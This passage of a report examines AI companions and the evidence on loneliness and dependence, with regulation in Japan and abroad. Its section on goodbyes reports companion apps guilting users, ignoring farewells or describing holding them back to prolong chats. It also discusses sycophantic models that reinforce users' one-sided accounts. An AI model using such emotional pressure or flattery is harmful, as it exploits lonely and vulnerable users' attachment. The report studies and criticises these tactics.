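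The ratings usually come from short, isolated exchanges, but people may talk to a companion for years. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) argues that such ratings favour what is immediately appealing over what is good for users in the long run.

Memory can make a model's tendency to agree with its user worse. A user who describes a quarrel with her daughter gives only her own side, and the model probably supports it. A saved note that the daughter is unreasonable may then shape the next conversation. The nursing-home resident who felt that RoBoHoN was on her side against other residents had to infer this from its behaviour, whereas a language model can state its support in writing and give reasons.

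### What the trials found

The most favourable results come from short conversations. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes talking to Jessie, an AI companion, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness, on a 100-point scale, fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with Jessie and from 38.4 to 31.3 with a person. It did not clearly change with YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing.

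The chatbot therefore did about as well as a human partner, but that partner was a stranger doing the same paid task, which is a low standard for companionship. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to Jessie and 46 to a person. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, though the results held when they included them.

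The researchers told another group that Jessie was human before they talked to it. Among the 32 who believed this, loneliness fell by 9.9 points, compared with 6.8 among people who knew they were talking to an AI. Relative to the spread of scores, the two effects were similar (0.30 and 0.25). Knowing that Jessie is an AI evidently doesn't remove the comfort, at least for 15 minutes. The comparison isn't fully random, because it leaves out most of this group, who didn't believe Jessie was human.

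In a second, week-long experiment, talking to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day reduced participants' loneliness throughout. Further tests suggested that feeling heard explained more of the benefit than the chatbot's conversational skill did. That fits the BOCCO emo trial, in which older people living alone valued sympathetic replies that human operators had written.

Longer trials are less encouraging. The 2026 review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes one in which texting a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than talking to a highly supportive chatbot. It also describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This result casts doubt on the assumption that companions are inherently addictive,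 although people whom researchers assign to a chatbot may differ from those who seek one out.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an OpenAI and MIT trial that asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which here means compulsive use with harmful consequences.

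Average loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, but so did contact with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or some other outside influence could explain both changes. The differences between groups were small. After allowing for time spent, people who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence than people who typed, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who chose their topics freely, but less emotionally dependent.

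Heavier users ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This result attracted the most attention, and it is better evidence than a single survey because the researchers controlled for participants' starting scores. But they didn't randomly assign how long people talked. Someone who quarrelled with a friend in the second week might have become lonelier and then used ChatGPT more. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

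Kirk and colleagues tested more directly whether a companion's manner affects attachment. They found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as expressing emotion, confiding in the user and claiming to have had life experiences. They added or subtracted this pattern as the model ran to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to extremely warm. They assigned 2,028 British adults to each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

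Participants at first rated the relationship-seeking versions more engaging by 11 points out of 100, but by only four points by the twentieth session. These versions also produced more attachment. Participants were six points sadder at the end of conversations than with the relationship-avoiding versions, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. The moderately warm version had the strongest effect, while the warmest put people off somewhat.

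After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional subjects had very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. These results are not alarming, but they are disappointing for a product people use for emotional support.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their feelings about the AI changed. About 23% came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early signal of dependency. Warmth seems to contribute, since the pattern appeared in about one more person for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The classification doesn't establish that these participants were dependent, because it doesn't show that they had lost control of their use or that it was harming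 them.

Participants whose AI could draw on their earlier conversations rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the version without this ability. Surprisingly, memory had no clear effect on how engaging participants found the AI or on their health. The warm versions seemed more personalised even to people whose AI had no memory of them. A companion's manner may therefore do more than its memory to make users feel known, though the AI had only four weeks of short chats to draw on.

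**Giving up AI.** In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for 14 days or one day, and blocked access to more than 30 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, half of what Moyle and colleagues call a small effect in their Paro trial. The 14-day group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey.

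Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. The likely explanation is that they had been asking a chatbot things they would otherwise have asked a colleague or a relative, as some participants described. Emotional state and general wellbeing didn't clearly improve. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers. They had also all agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial probably missed anyone who couldn't bear to give it up.

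*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions with less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This is a prediction from patterns of use, not an experimental result. Together, the studies make it fairly clear that a conversation can relieve loneliness for a while, but none shows that months of companionship leave people less lonely. The measured harms are small on average, but averages can hide serious harm to a few people. None of these trials focused on people with dementia or on older people living alone.

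### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps already plead with users to stay, while a robot dog that whimpers when its subscription is about to expire is hypothetical. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps by having another AI play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, this AI exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

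In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used emotional pressure. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or suggested the companion would suffer. Others hinted at something worth staying for, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. In the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, the rate was zero.

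The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and send a goodbye message, then randomly varied the chatbot's reply. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
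| The companion needs the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A demand for an answer first | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| One more thing to say before the user goes | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Every tactic kept people talking longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity explained the effect of the last tactic, and anger helped explain why people answered the others. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, and some reassured the chatbot.

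An extra minute or so is a small harm to a healthy adult in an experiment, but it could matter more to someone who is attached to the companion and goes through this late every night. The tactics may also be bad for business, since they made people in a further experiment more inclined to stop using the app. Many users, however, never encounter the tactics because they leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of conversations the researchers examined, only 12% to 23% contained a goodbye, though the share was higher in long conversations.

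De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies use these replies to keep customers, and several of the apps earn money from advertising or subscriptions. But the audit can't prove intent. Users create most of Character.ai's characters, for example, and a model trained on romantic fiction might write a clingy farewell without anyone asking for one. Still, Flourish's result shows that a company can avoid such replies, and a company that knowingly leaves them in place is responsible for them whether or not it intended them.

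### Who confides in AI in Japan

Japan's Consumer Commission surveyed 1,442 users of generative AI in February 2026, with 103 men or boys and 103 women or girls in each of seven age groups. Among girls aged 10 to 19, 52.4% used AI to discuss their worries. The figure was 23.3% both for boys of the same age and for the whole sample. It was 36.9% for women in their twenties, 34.0% for women in their thirties and 31.1% for women in their forties.

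The figure in Kyodo News' *Half of Japan teenage girls turn to AI for advice* covers only girls who already used AI, which the article mentions but the headline omits. About 55% of the 30,001 people in the commission's preliminary survey had ever used AI, so the share of all teenage girls could be considerably lower. The 52.4% also represents just 54 girls. Even if the sample were random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 62%, and an online panel isn't quite a random sample. The gap between girls and boys is still too large to dismiss.

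People can discuss a worry with ChatGPT without having it as a companion. More than 90% of those who used AI in daily life used it for less than an hour a day. When the commission asked users of conversational AI whom they found easiest to consult, 36% named their spouse or partner, 16% a friend, 16% their mother and 11% AI, which came fourth. People who consulted AI about problems with friends or relatives were especially likely to say that such problems are hard to raise with another person.

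Teenage girls were also more likely to trust AI's advice on personal relationships, with 63.1% trusting it at least to some extent, compared with 38.6% of the whole sample. This is a concern because training a model on approval can make it too agreeable, and agreement is most tempting and hardest to check when the advice is about a quarrel. One respondent complained that AI only ever answered in the affirmative.

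Of all respondents, 10.1% felt that AI had reduced their loneliness and 3.2% that it had increased it. Among teenage girls, 18.4% felt less lonely, but 11.7% were communicating less with other people. One respondent could now sleep after talking through night-time worries with AI. Another sometimes found AI more fun to talk to than people and felt uneasy about it. These are respondents' own impressions, and the American trial of giving up AI suggests that users may not notice the contact they have lost.

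Older people were much less likely to confide in AI. In the commission's sample, 13.6% of women and 6.8% of men aged 70 or over discussed worries with it. But a survey of 1,449 adults by JIPDEC (2026), a foundation that works on data protection, found that women in their sixties and seventies were relatively likely to choose AI over a person for advice on relationships. A JIPDEC representative later put the figure at 47.8%. The two surveys asked different questions. More older people may be willing to consult AI than currently do, in which case the number of older users could rise quickly once the products become easier to use.

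### Nomura's account of dependence

Tatsuya Nomura of Ryukoku University studies how people respond to robots and AI. At a Consumer Commission panel in June 2026, he defined dependence as a habit that once benefited a person but has become automatic, harmful and hard to control (Consumer Commission, *Minutes of the Fourth Meeting of the Expert Panel on AI Technology and Consumer Issues*, 2026).

Psychologists commonly distinguish dependence on substances, on activities such as gambling, and on relationships. Nomura thinks conversational AI can combine dependence on an activity with dependence on a relationship. Part of the dependence is habit, as when someone can no longer write an email or choose a meal without asking the AI. The rest resembles a relationship with a person who is always available and convenient. Either can occur without the other. A student who uses AI for every essay may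 feel nothing for it, while someone who talks to it for only ten minutes a day may be unable to settle any disagreement without its reassurance.

His explanation of how this could arise starts with counselling. People increasingly treat their problems as matters for individual therapy, and AI is a cheap way to provide it. A human counsellor may help clients question the story they tell about themselves, but some people would rather protect that story, and a sycophantic AI will help them do so. Nomura expects particular risk for people with narcissistic tendencies and for socially anxious people, who in his research found robots and AI easier to talk to than other people. Young people may also come to enjoy the conversations much as they enjoy games.

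This is a model of what might happen, which he published in 2024, and the links in it still need testing. To test them, researchers must first be able to measure dependence. Nomura's slides list six signs that they usually look for:

- the activity dominates the person's life
- it changes their mood
- they need more of it for the same effect
- stopping is unpleasant
- it conflicts with work or other interests
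- they relapse after giving it up

Nomura argues that existing questionnaires about AI concentrate on these signs and on how often people do things, so they measure habit but largely miss the relationship. He also doubts that a foreign questionnaire would capture the emotional side in Japan, because in his view *amae*, roughly the wish to be indulged and looked after by someone close, differs from what Americans mean by dependence. He has drafted questions for a Japanese scale, using an existing scale of dependence on other people as a guide, and is now checking whether they measure what they should.

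The case for including the relationship is strong. Including *amae* is harder to justify, because wanting to be looked after is an ordinary part of many close relationships. A scale that counted it as a symptom could classify a contented Aibo owner as dependent. Nomura's definition could avoid this because it requires harm and loss of control, but the scale would need separate questions about those. Researchers could also test whether Japan needs its own scale by giving Japanese users both kinds and seeing which better predicts trouble at home or work.

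Kaori Karasawa, a psychologist on the panel, warned that once a scale exists, its questions effectively define dependence, and that people may use it to diagnose themselves or officials may use it to label others. Nomura responded by proposing to measure several dimensions instead of producing a single score. That would help, but people could still combine the scores into one.

Nomura was pessimistic about sycophancy. He told the panel that companies sell conversational AI by getting people to keep using it, so they won't give up a quality that brings users back. The incentive is real, but participants in Kirk and colleagues' study gradually warmed to the versions that did not seek a relationship, so a company that cares about customers a year from now has some reason to make its companion less eager.

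### Language models in robot bodies

Sharp, which makes RoBoHoN, began selling a smaller talking robot called Poketomo in November 2025. It looks like a meerkat and fits in a bag. It converses using a language model and draws on what its owner has told it before. Owners pay a subscription and can also talk to the same character through a phone app.

Poketomo has the appealing body of a social robot but not a fixed set of lines, so Sharp can't review every sentence it will speak. A body makes a companion easier for others to notice. A visiting daughter may see the robot on the table and hear it talking, but she might never learn about an app on her mother's phone. That advantage shrinks when the mother carries the robot in her handbag and its character is also on her phone.

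Nomura includes such robots in his definition of conversational AI. He would like to find out whether a very humanlike body increases dependence, and whether an obviously mechanical one, like C-3PO in *Star Wars*, reduces it. The chatbot and Paro trials can't be used to test this, because the chatbots had no body and Paro doesn't speak. A soft body might add to the attachment that the words create, or owners might treat the robot more playfully, as many Aibo owners do.

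### When the company changes the model

A language-model companion can change completely while still working. In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed the app's erotic role-play. The companions kept their names and appearance but began to reject advances they had previously accepted. De Freitas and colleagues note in their study of goodbyes that users reported reactions resembling grief. The company restored the feature for existing users some weeks later.

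OpenAI met similar protests in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Some users had grown attached to the older model's warmth and complained that its successor was cold. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, but withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. These users had become attached to a general assistant that OpenAI did not sell mainly as a companion.

Owners of the first Aibo could look for someone to repair it. Replika's users could still open the app and talk, but the companion no longer behaved like the one they knew, and they had nothing to repair. Saved conversations don't solve this, because a different model will continue the same history in a different way.

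Protests come from the people who mind most, so they can't show how common such distress is. Kirk and colleagues provide some evidence from ordinary users. Sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend time saying goodbye to the AI. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Although a company retiring a companion can't prevent all distress, it can decide how the companion responds to users' goodbyes.

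## What Japan and other governments now require of emotional AI

No AI-specific rule in Japan prohibits a company from building a companion that pleads with users to stay, or from closing one without warning. The government describes excessive dependence as a risk but leaves companies to decide what to do about it. China, California, New York and the European Union have binding rules with penalties. These mostly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to protect children, and they do rather little for older adults who live alone.

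### Japan's AI Act and official guidance

Japan's parliament passed the country's first general law on AI, usually called the AI Act, in May 2025. It mainly aims to promote AI research and use. Companies must cooperate with government measures on AI, but those that refuse face no penalty.

Article 16 is the part most likely to matter for AI companions. Under it, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the government gathers information about AI, analyses cases in which improper use has violated people's rights or interests, and then gives companies guidance or advice or takes other necessary measures. If officials learned that an app was telling users it would suffer if they left, they could investigate and advise the company to stop. The company could decline, and officials would then need a different law to force it to comply. They would also have to decide whether the messages had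 violated anyone's rights or interests, which would be difficult if the harm was an hour of lost sleep.

The Act also provides for a general guideline. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and cabinet, adopted it in December 2025. The *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) mentions "excessive dependence" once, in a list of social risks that also includes disinformation, discrimination and crime. It sets no specific duty to prevent dependence and, by design, no single standard of appropriate AI.

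The guideline is more specific about what businesses, including foreign ones, should tell users. They should explain how their AI works, what its limits are, what data they collect for training and how reliable the output is, and provide a contact point for questions. This is sensible advice, but a company could follow all of it and still sell a character that pleads with users not to log off.

The AI Guidelines for Business, from the communications and economy ministries, address emotional AI more directly. The ministries ask companies not to build AI meant to manipulate people's decisions or emotions unfairly, and to take measures against over-reliance. Their example of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. That doesn't describe someone who knows an AI companion's advice is poor but can't stop talking to it. The 2026 edition, version 1.2,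 is still voluntary, but it adds material on AI agents and on AI that acts through machines, which makes the guidelines more relevant to robots.

### The 2026 Basic Plan and possible changes to the Act

By July 2026 the government was taking emotional effects somewhat more seriously. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), it acknowledged concerns about excessive dependence on AI and about AI's effect on human relationships. It promised research on psychological effects, more public advice services for people harmed by AI, and steps to get businesses to set up their own complaint systems. It also promised "necessary measures as appropriate" to keep young people safe, with the Children and Families Agency in charge, but didn't specify any.

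The plan's later discussion of dependence is mostly about thinking. The government wants to avoid dependence that leads to "shallow thinking", and proposes education and offline learning. These may help a student who uses AI for every essay, but they offer little to a widow who thinks clearly and has nobody else to talk to in the evening. The plan contains no measures on companions for older people. It mentions age mainly as a reason some people might use AI too little, and the government wants more AI in long-term care, among other fields.

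The plan also refers to a 2026 amendment to Japan's privacy law. The amendment will let companies pass personal data to third parties without consent if the recipients use it only for AI development or similar work that counts as compiling statistics. It includes penalties for breaking these conditions, and officials are still drafting the detailed rules. Depending on those rules, the exception could cover some of what people tell a companion. Many users would probably object, judging by the Chiba University survey on sharing data with robot companies.

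The government may amend the AI Act. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government AI Strategy Panel Presents Draft Vision for 2030* (2026) describes a working group of seven experts that planned to begin discussing possible amendments on 28 October. The group focuses on serious danger to life and physical safety from the misuse or unexpected behaviour of highly capable AI. A different working group covers AI's effects on education and on people's minds and bodies, along with new ways of working, so psychological effects are currently being considered separately from changes to the law.

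### What the Consumer Commission's panel has discussed

The most detailed official discussion of companions has taken place at the Consumer Commission, whose expert panel on AI first met in February 2026. The panel's ten members include Maruyama, the deputy chair, and Nomura, whose account of dependence shaped much of the June discussion. By late November the panel had not issued a final report or announced a date for one, but the secretariat presented a five-page outline on 26 November.

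The secretariat argues in the outline that AI's benefits and risks come from the same conversations, because responding closely to one person's needs makes a companion useful but can also give it too much influence over that person. The influence builds gradually, people may not notice it, and it is hard to correct afterwards, so the secretariat wants protection that doesn't depend on anyone first recognising the harm. It also acknowledges that researchers are still working out how much of the harm AI causes.

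This argument does not yet come with specific obligations. The outline divides the work among government, independent evaluators and industry bodies, companies' own management, and consumer groups. One planned section covers the features of "consumer protection by design", which means building safeguards into a product from the start. Another covers the significance of Article 16. That article only partly fits the secretariat's reasoning. It lets the government study AI in general, but guidance to companies is supposed to follow from identified cases.

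Panel members have also heard how companies might profit from loneliness. At the June meeting recorded by the Consumer Commission, Sakashita of JIPDEC, the data-protection foundation, described health-food sellers who infer from browsing records that someone lives alone and is worried about dementia, then show that person advertisements about not becoming a burden on the family. JIPDEC had found similar methods in the marketing of monitoring services and end-of-life planning. Sakashita stressed that only some businesses do this, and did not name them. JIPDEC is concerned that months of conversation with an AI could reveal which customers find it hardest to refuse, and when.

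The panel's chair, Soichiro Kozuka, asked whether regulators should deal with dependence in the underlying model or in the apps built on it. Nomura answered that it depends on where a company can adjust sycophancy. A rule for companion apps would apply to Cotomo but could miss people who become attached to ChatGPT, as some users of GPT-4o did. Regulating models would cover both, but it would also affect software with unrelated uses, such as writing invoices.

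Later that month the panel discussed how much users can protect themselves. According to the Consumer Commission's *Minutes of the Fifth Meeting of the Expert Panel on AI Technology and Consumer Issues* (2026), Toshie Takahashi, who had earlier observed Aibo and Paro in a Tokyo care home, wanted clearer labels on AI-generated material. She also warned against treating AI as a person. Many young people she had interviewed thought learning to handle the risks would work better than regulation, which can't keep up. Kaori Karasawa objected that this puts too much of a burden on people who find it difficult, and asked how governments and companies could make it easier to choose not to use AI.

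Nomura doubted that companies would ever stop making AI seem human, since this makes conversation flow better. He also thought Japanese people are especially inclined to treat objects as human, which could make it harder for countries to agree on rules. His evidence was the Tamagotchi, the Japanese virtual pet of the 1990s, but it was a craze in many other countries too, so it is poor evidence of a national trait.

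### The plan to legislate on dark patterns

Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency plans to legislate on dark patterns, which are screens and procedures that steer people into choices they didn't intend. Sakashita's examples include subscriptions that are hard to cancel, automatic renewals and false claims that stock is running out. A law against these would help companion users cancel a paid service.

It is less clear whether such a law would cover the conversation itself. A chatbot that answers a goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say, as in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, hides no button and leaves the user free to go. A law that defines dark patterns by screen layout would not cover this tactic. Defining them by their effect on the user's choice might cover it, but might also cover a great deal of ordinary charm. A narrower rule could require a companion to accept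 a clear goodbye, whatever words it uses.

### Binding rules in China, the United States and Europe

Suppose an 80-year-old woman talks to a companion app from seven in the evening until half past ten. What the app must show her during those three and a half hours depends on where she lives.

| Rules | What they cover | What the company must show her | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Act and guidelines | AI in general | Nothing at any set time | None |
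| China's measures on human-like interactive AI | Services that simulate a human personality and engage users emotionally | That it is an AI, and a reminder to pause after two hours | Warnings and orders to correct, up to suspension of the service |
| California's SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | That it is an AI, if a reasonable person could think it was human | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
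| New York's companion law | AI designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship | That it is not human, at the start and again after three hours | Up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | AI that interacts directly with people | That it is an AI, unless this is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

New York's law took effect in November 2025, California's in January 2026, and China's measures on 15 July 2026. The duty in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, though the EU has postponed other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems.

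Whether a law covers a particular robot depends on the law's definitions. Paro is outside all four foreign regimes because it neither talks nor imitates a human. Sharp's Poketomo, a talking meerkat, would probably fall under California's law if Sharp sold it there, since it converses freely and draws on what its owner has said before. New York's definition is narrower. It covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions without prompting, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters, so a companion that never asked how its user was feeling might not be covered.

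Both American laws require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. The requirement covers adults as well as children, and may well be the most valuable part of either law.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploits vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

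The requirement of significant harm makes Article 5 hard to apply to companions that try to delay a user's goodbye. The most effective tactic that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people for an average of 98 seconds, which few people would call significant harm. The case would be much stronger against a companion that pressed a confused widow to spend her savings. Under the rule on vulnerability, it is enough that the system had this effect, whereas Japan's rule on exploiting romantic feelings requires the seller to know about them. A regulator can also act under Article 5, so the widow need not sue.

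### Disclosure

The foreign rules are most alike on disclosure, which is also the easiest duty to meet. Telling people that they are talking to an AI costs companies almost nothing, and short trials suggest that people still find the conversation comforting. But the required notices cover only that fact. None of the four regimes makes a company explain that the character can't miss its user, or what it will remember next week.

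California's test also works badly for people with dementia, because whether a "reasonable person" would be misled is a poor guide to what a confused person believes. The EU has a similar exception for what is obvious to a reasonably observant person, though under the Act's introductory text companies should take account of age and disability if a system is meant for people in those groups. New York avoids this problem by always requiring the notice, though the one at the start of an interaction is required no more than once a day.

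Even a standard notice that the user is talking to a machine can be wrong. Laws written for language models are based on the assumption that the danger is a machine passing as a person, but remote operators wrote most of BOCCO emo's conversation, so the danger was that users would mistake a person for a machine.

Warnings also have little value if the product then contradicts them. Emi Kato, head of Consumer Rights Japan, told the panel in July about a 2024 test of chatbots by Consumers International, a federation of consumer organisations. Every chatbot warned users not to seek medical advice from it, but many then gave the advice anyway. The strength of the warning varied with the user's location.

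### Dependence and vulnerable users

China regulates dependence most directly, but its two-hour reminder is triggered only by continuous use. The average session in the Hachioji chatbot trial, at about an hour, was too short to trigger it. Someone who opened an app for ten minutes every hour through the night wouldn't see it either. Yet it would appear during one long, harmless evening spent talking about films. The reminder is a simple precaution that users can presumably dismiss, and it only weakly targets the loss of control that Nomura describes.

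China's rules prohibit companies from offering minors virtual partners or virtual relatives. Officials can check compliance without measuring anyone's dependence, but companies have to know which users are minors, which usually means collecting more personal data. The ban also prevents some harmless uses, such as a virtual grandmother who helps a child with spelling.

California's law is milder. A company must remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. New York requires a three-hour notice for users of all ages, but the notice doesn't have to suggest a break.

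China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that included an article on older users. The draft required companies to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and to alert that contact if the user's life, health or property was in danger. It also prohibited services that simulate an older user's relatives.

The emergency contact is a good idea for someone who lives alone, because it brings in another person when nobody else can hear the conversation. But it could also be intrusive. An 80-year-old may have good reasons not to want her son to know what she tells an app, and she might lose some independence after a false alarm. The proposed ban on simulated relatives is harder to defend for all older people, because age is a poor guide to whether someone can judge what the machine is. The ban would stop a confused woman from mistaking software for her dead husband,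 but it would also stop a clear-headed widower from choosing to hear his wife's voice again.

### Ending a service

The rules give users the least protection when a company withdraws a companion. The American companion laws and the EU AI Act don't require a company to warn users before it retires a character or changes its personality. Japan's December 2025 guideline recommends that companies prepare a business continuity plan, but this is for emergencies and system failures, and no failure had occurred when Gatebox ended Kondo's conversations with Hatsune Miku.

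Here too, the Chinese draft came closest to dealing with attachment. It would have required companies to handle the removal of a feature properly, for instance by telling users in advance. It also required them to let users leave easily and to stop when asked, which directly addresses the goodbye tactics.

European consumer law gives some protection outside the AI Act. Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content, a company that changes a service in a way that leaves the user significantly worse off must normally give notice and let the user end the contract free of charge. It can avoid this by letting the user keep the old version at no extra cost. Ending the contract is a fair remedy for most software, but a Replika user whose companion had changed overnight would probably have preferred to keep the old version.

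Advance notice gives people time to prepare for the loss and say goodbye, as many participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues chose to do.

### The dispute over soft law

Supporters of Japan's approach can point to trials that found conversations with AI bring short-term comfort and cause only small harms on average. A strict limit on warmth or hours would take some of that comfort from many people to prevent a harm that researchers can't yet measure well. If the government had to write a binding rule now, it would probably set a numerical limit that might be wrong.

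Guidance is also easier to revise than law. The government intends to update its Basic Plan about once a year, while a parliament may take years to return to a law. Guidance can also draw on existing practices. In 2024 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body, published a voluntary standard on the ethics of machines that imitate empathy. According to Kato, its examples include both social robots and chatbots, so it already applies to both, whereas separate laws could easily entrench the division between them. Japan's robot makers also arranged foster homes and memory transfers without any law requiring them to.

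Japan's AI guidelines are soft law, but companies that sell companions must still obey the country's privacy and consumer contract laws, even on matters the guidelines leave open.

The main objection to voluntary guidance is that companies must give up profitable practices to follow it, which is why Nomura expects sycophancy to persist. A company that avoids manipulative goodbyes, as the maker of Flourish does, gets no protection from competitors that use them. As Nomura also pointed out, Japan cannot easily solve this alone, since many of the largest suppliers are foreign.

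Soft law also depends on somebody noticing when it fails. Kato obtained the subject lines of 50 AI-related complaints that consumer centres received in December 2025. Six concerned apps and software, six concerned AI customer service, and eleven concerned investments, side jobs or courses. The other 27 were too vague to classify. No category concerned AI companions, though some of the unclear complaints could. Kato thinks the centres struggle to detect AI's influence on people's decisions and that many cases never become complaints.

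More advice services may do little to change this, because someone who relies on a companion may well ask the companion whether she relies on it too much. According to the summary of a February 2026 meeting between consumer groups and Japan's National Consumer Affairs Center, many people now ask an AI about their problem before they contact a counsellor, and some assume the counsellor is wrong when the answers differ.

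Otsuka, a panel member from Osaka University, accepts that Japanese law can't fully regulate global services but doesn't think this justifies doing nothing. Japan has usually waited for Europe and the United States to settle their rules and then followed them. Otsuka fears that this is now too slow, and would accept some risk that Japan's rules will later not match international standards. Kozuka also wants the panel to draw a line, even a provisional one. He thinks countries can have different policies as long as companies know what to adjust in each.

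The two sides are closer on which duties should be binding. Guidance can cover how warm a companion may be and how much it should remember, because the answers are still uncertain. There is much less reason to delay binding rules on stopping after a clear goodbye, referring a suicidal user to a crisis service, or announcing a closure in advance. These duties are easy to describe and take few resources to meet, and a regulator could check compliance without deciding which users are dependent. The outline's sections on government measures and design could include all of them, but as of late November those sections contained no specific requirements.

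## Whether the Japanese norms carry over to language-model companions

Japan has few binding rules on AI companions, so users depend heavily on established norms, most of which developed around robots. Four of these norms might carry over to language-model companions. People tolerate attachment to a machine when someone else is around. They enjoy pretending that it has feelings when it is plainly a machine. Care workers mediate between the robot and vulnerable users, and owners expect the maker to repair the robot or help them part with it. If these norms come from something peculiar to Japanese culture, other countries will find them hard to adopt.

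### The case for animism

The usual cultural explanation is animism, the belief that spirits can inhabit objects, animals and places. *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) presents a strong version of this explanation that doesn't depend on anyone literally believing in spirits.

The argument starts from evidence that early societies in both East and West held animist beliefs. Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, kept these beliefs and finds divinity in seas, mountains and flowers. Medieval Christianity instead ranked everything in a "great chain of being", with rocks at the bottom, followed by plants, animals, humans, angels and God. Secular Westerners stopped believing in the angels but still place humans at the centre.

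On this account, a capable robot threatens both a Westerner's job and her sense that humans are special. A Japanese person could lose her job too, but being special matters less to her, so she can accept the robot as one more thing with its own place in the world. More than 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices, whatever they believe. Old ways of life can also influence people who have given them up. In China, for example, people in historically rice-growing regions still tend to think differently from people in wheat-growing regions.

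The thesis fits the Aibo funerals well, but it is less convincing about individuals. In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) recount that Japanese robotics researchers often cited Shinto animism as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, yet none admitted to believing in it personally. Yam and colleagues could reasonably reply that a cultural habit doesn't require personal belief, but that would make the thesis harder to test.

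### How Japan acquired its robot tradition

Šabanović (2014) argues in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* that researchers, companies and the government put much of this tradition together themselves. She worked in Paro's laboratory for four months in 2005 and interviewed researchers at sixteen other laboratories.

*Karakuri*, mechanical dolls from the Edo period (1600 to 1867), had fallen into relative obscurity before the 1960s, when they became useful evidence that Japan had not merely copied foreign technology. Exhibitions often present them as the ancestors of today's robots, though popular pictures of robots in the 1930s showed threatening machines arriving from abroad. In 2005, when the economy ministry wanted "partner robots" to become a growth industry, the World Expo in Aichi displayed the dolls at the entrance to its robot pavilion. Paro comes with a birth certificate modelled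 on a Japanese family register. The certificate gives the robot's birthplace as Nanto, where a factory assembles it, though Shibata had developed it partly at MIT and the University of Zurich.

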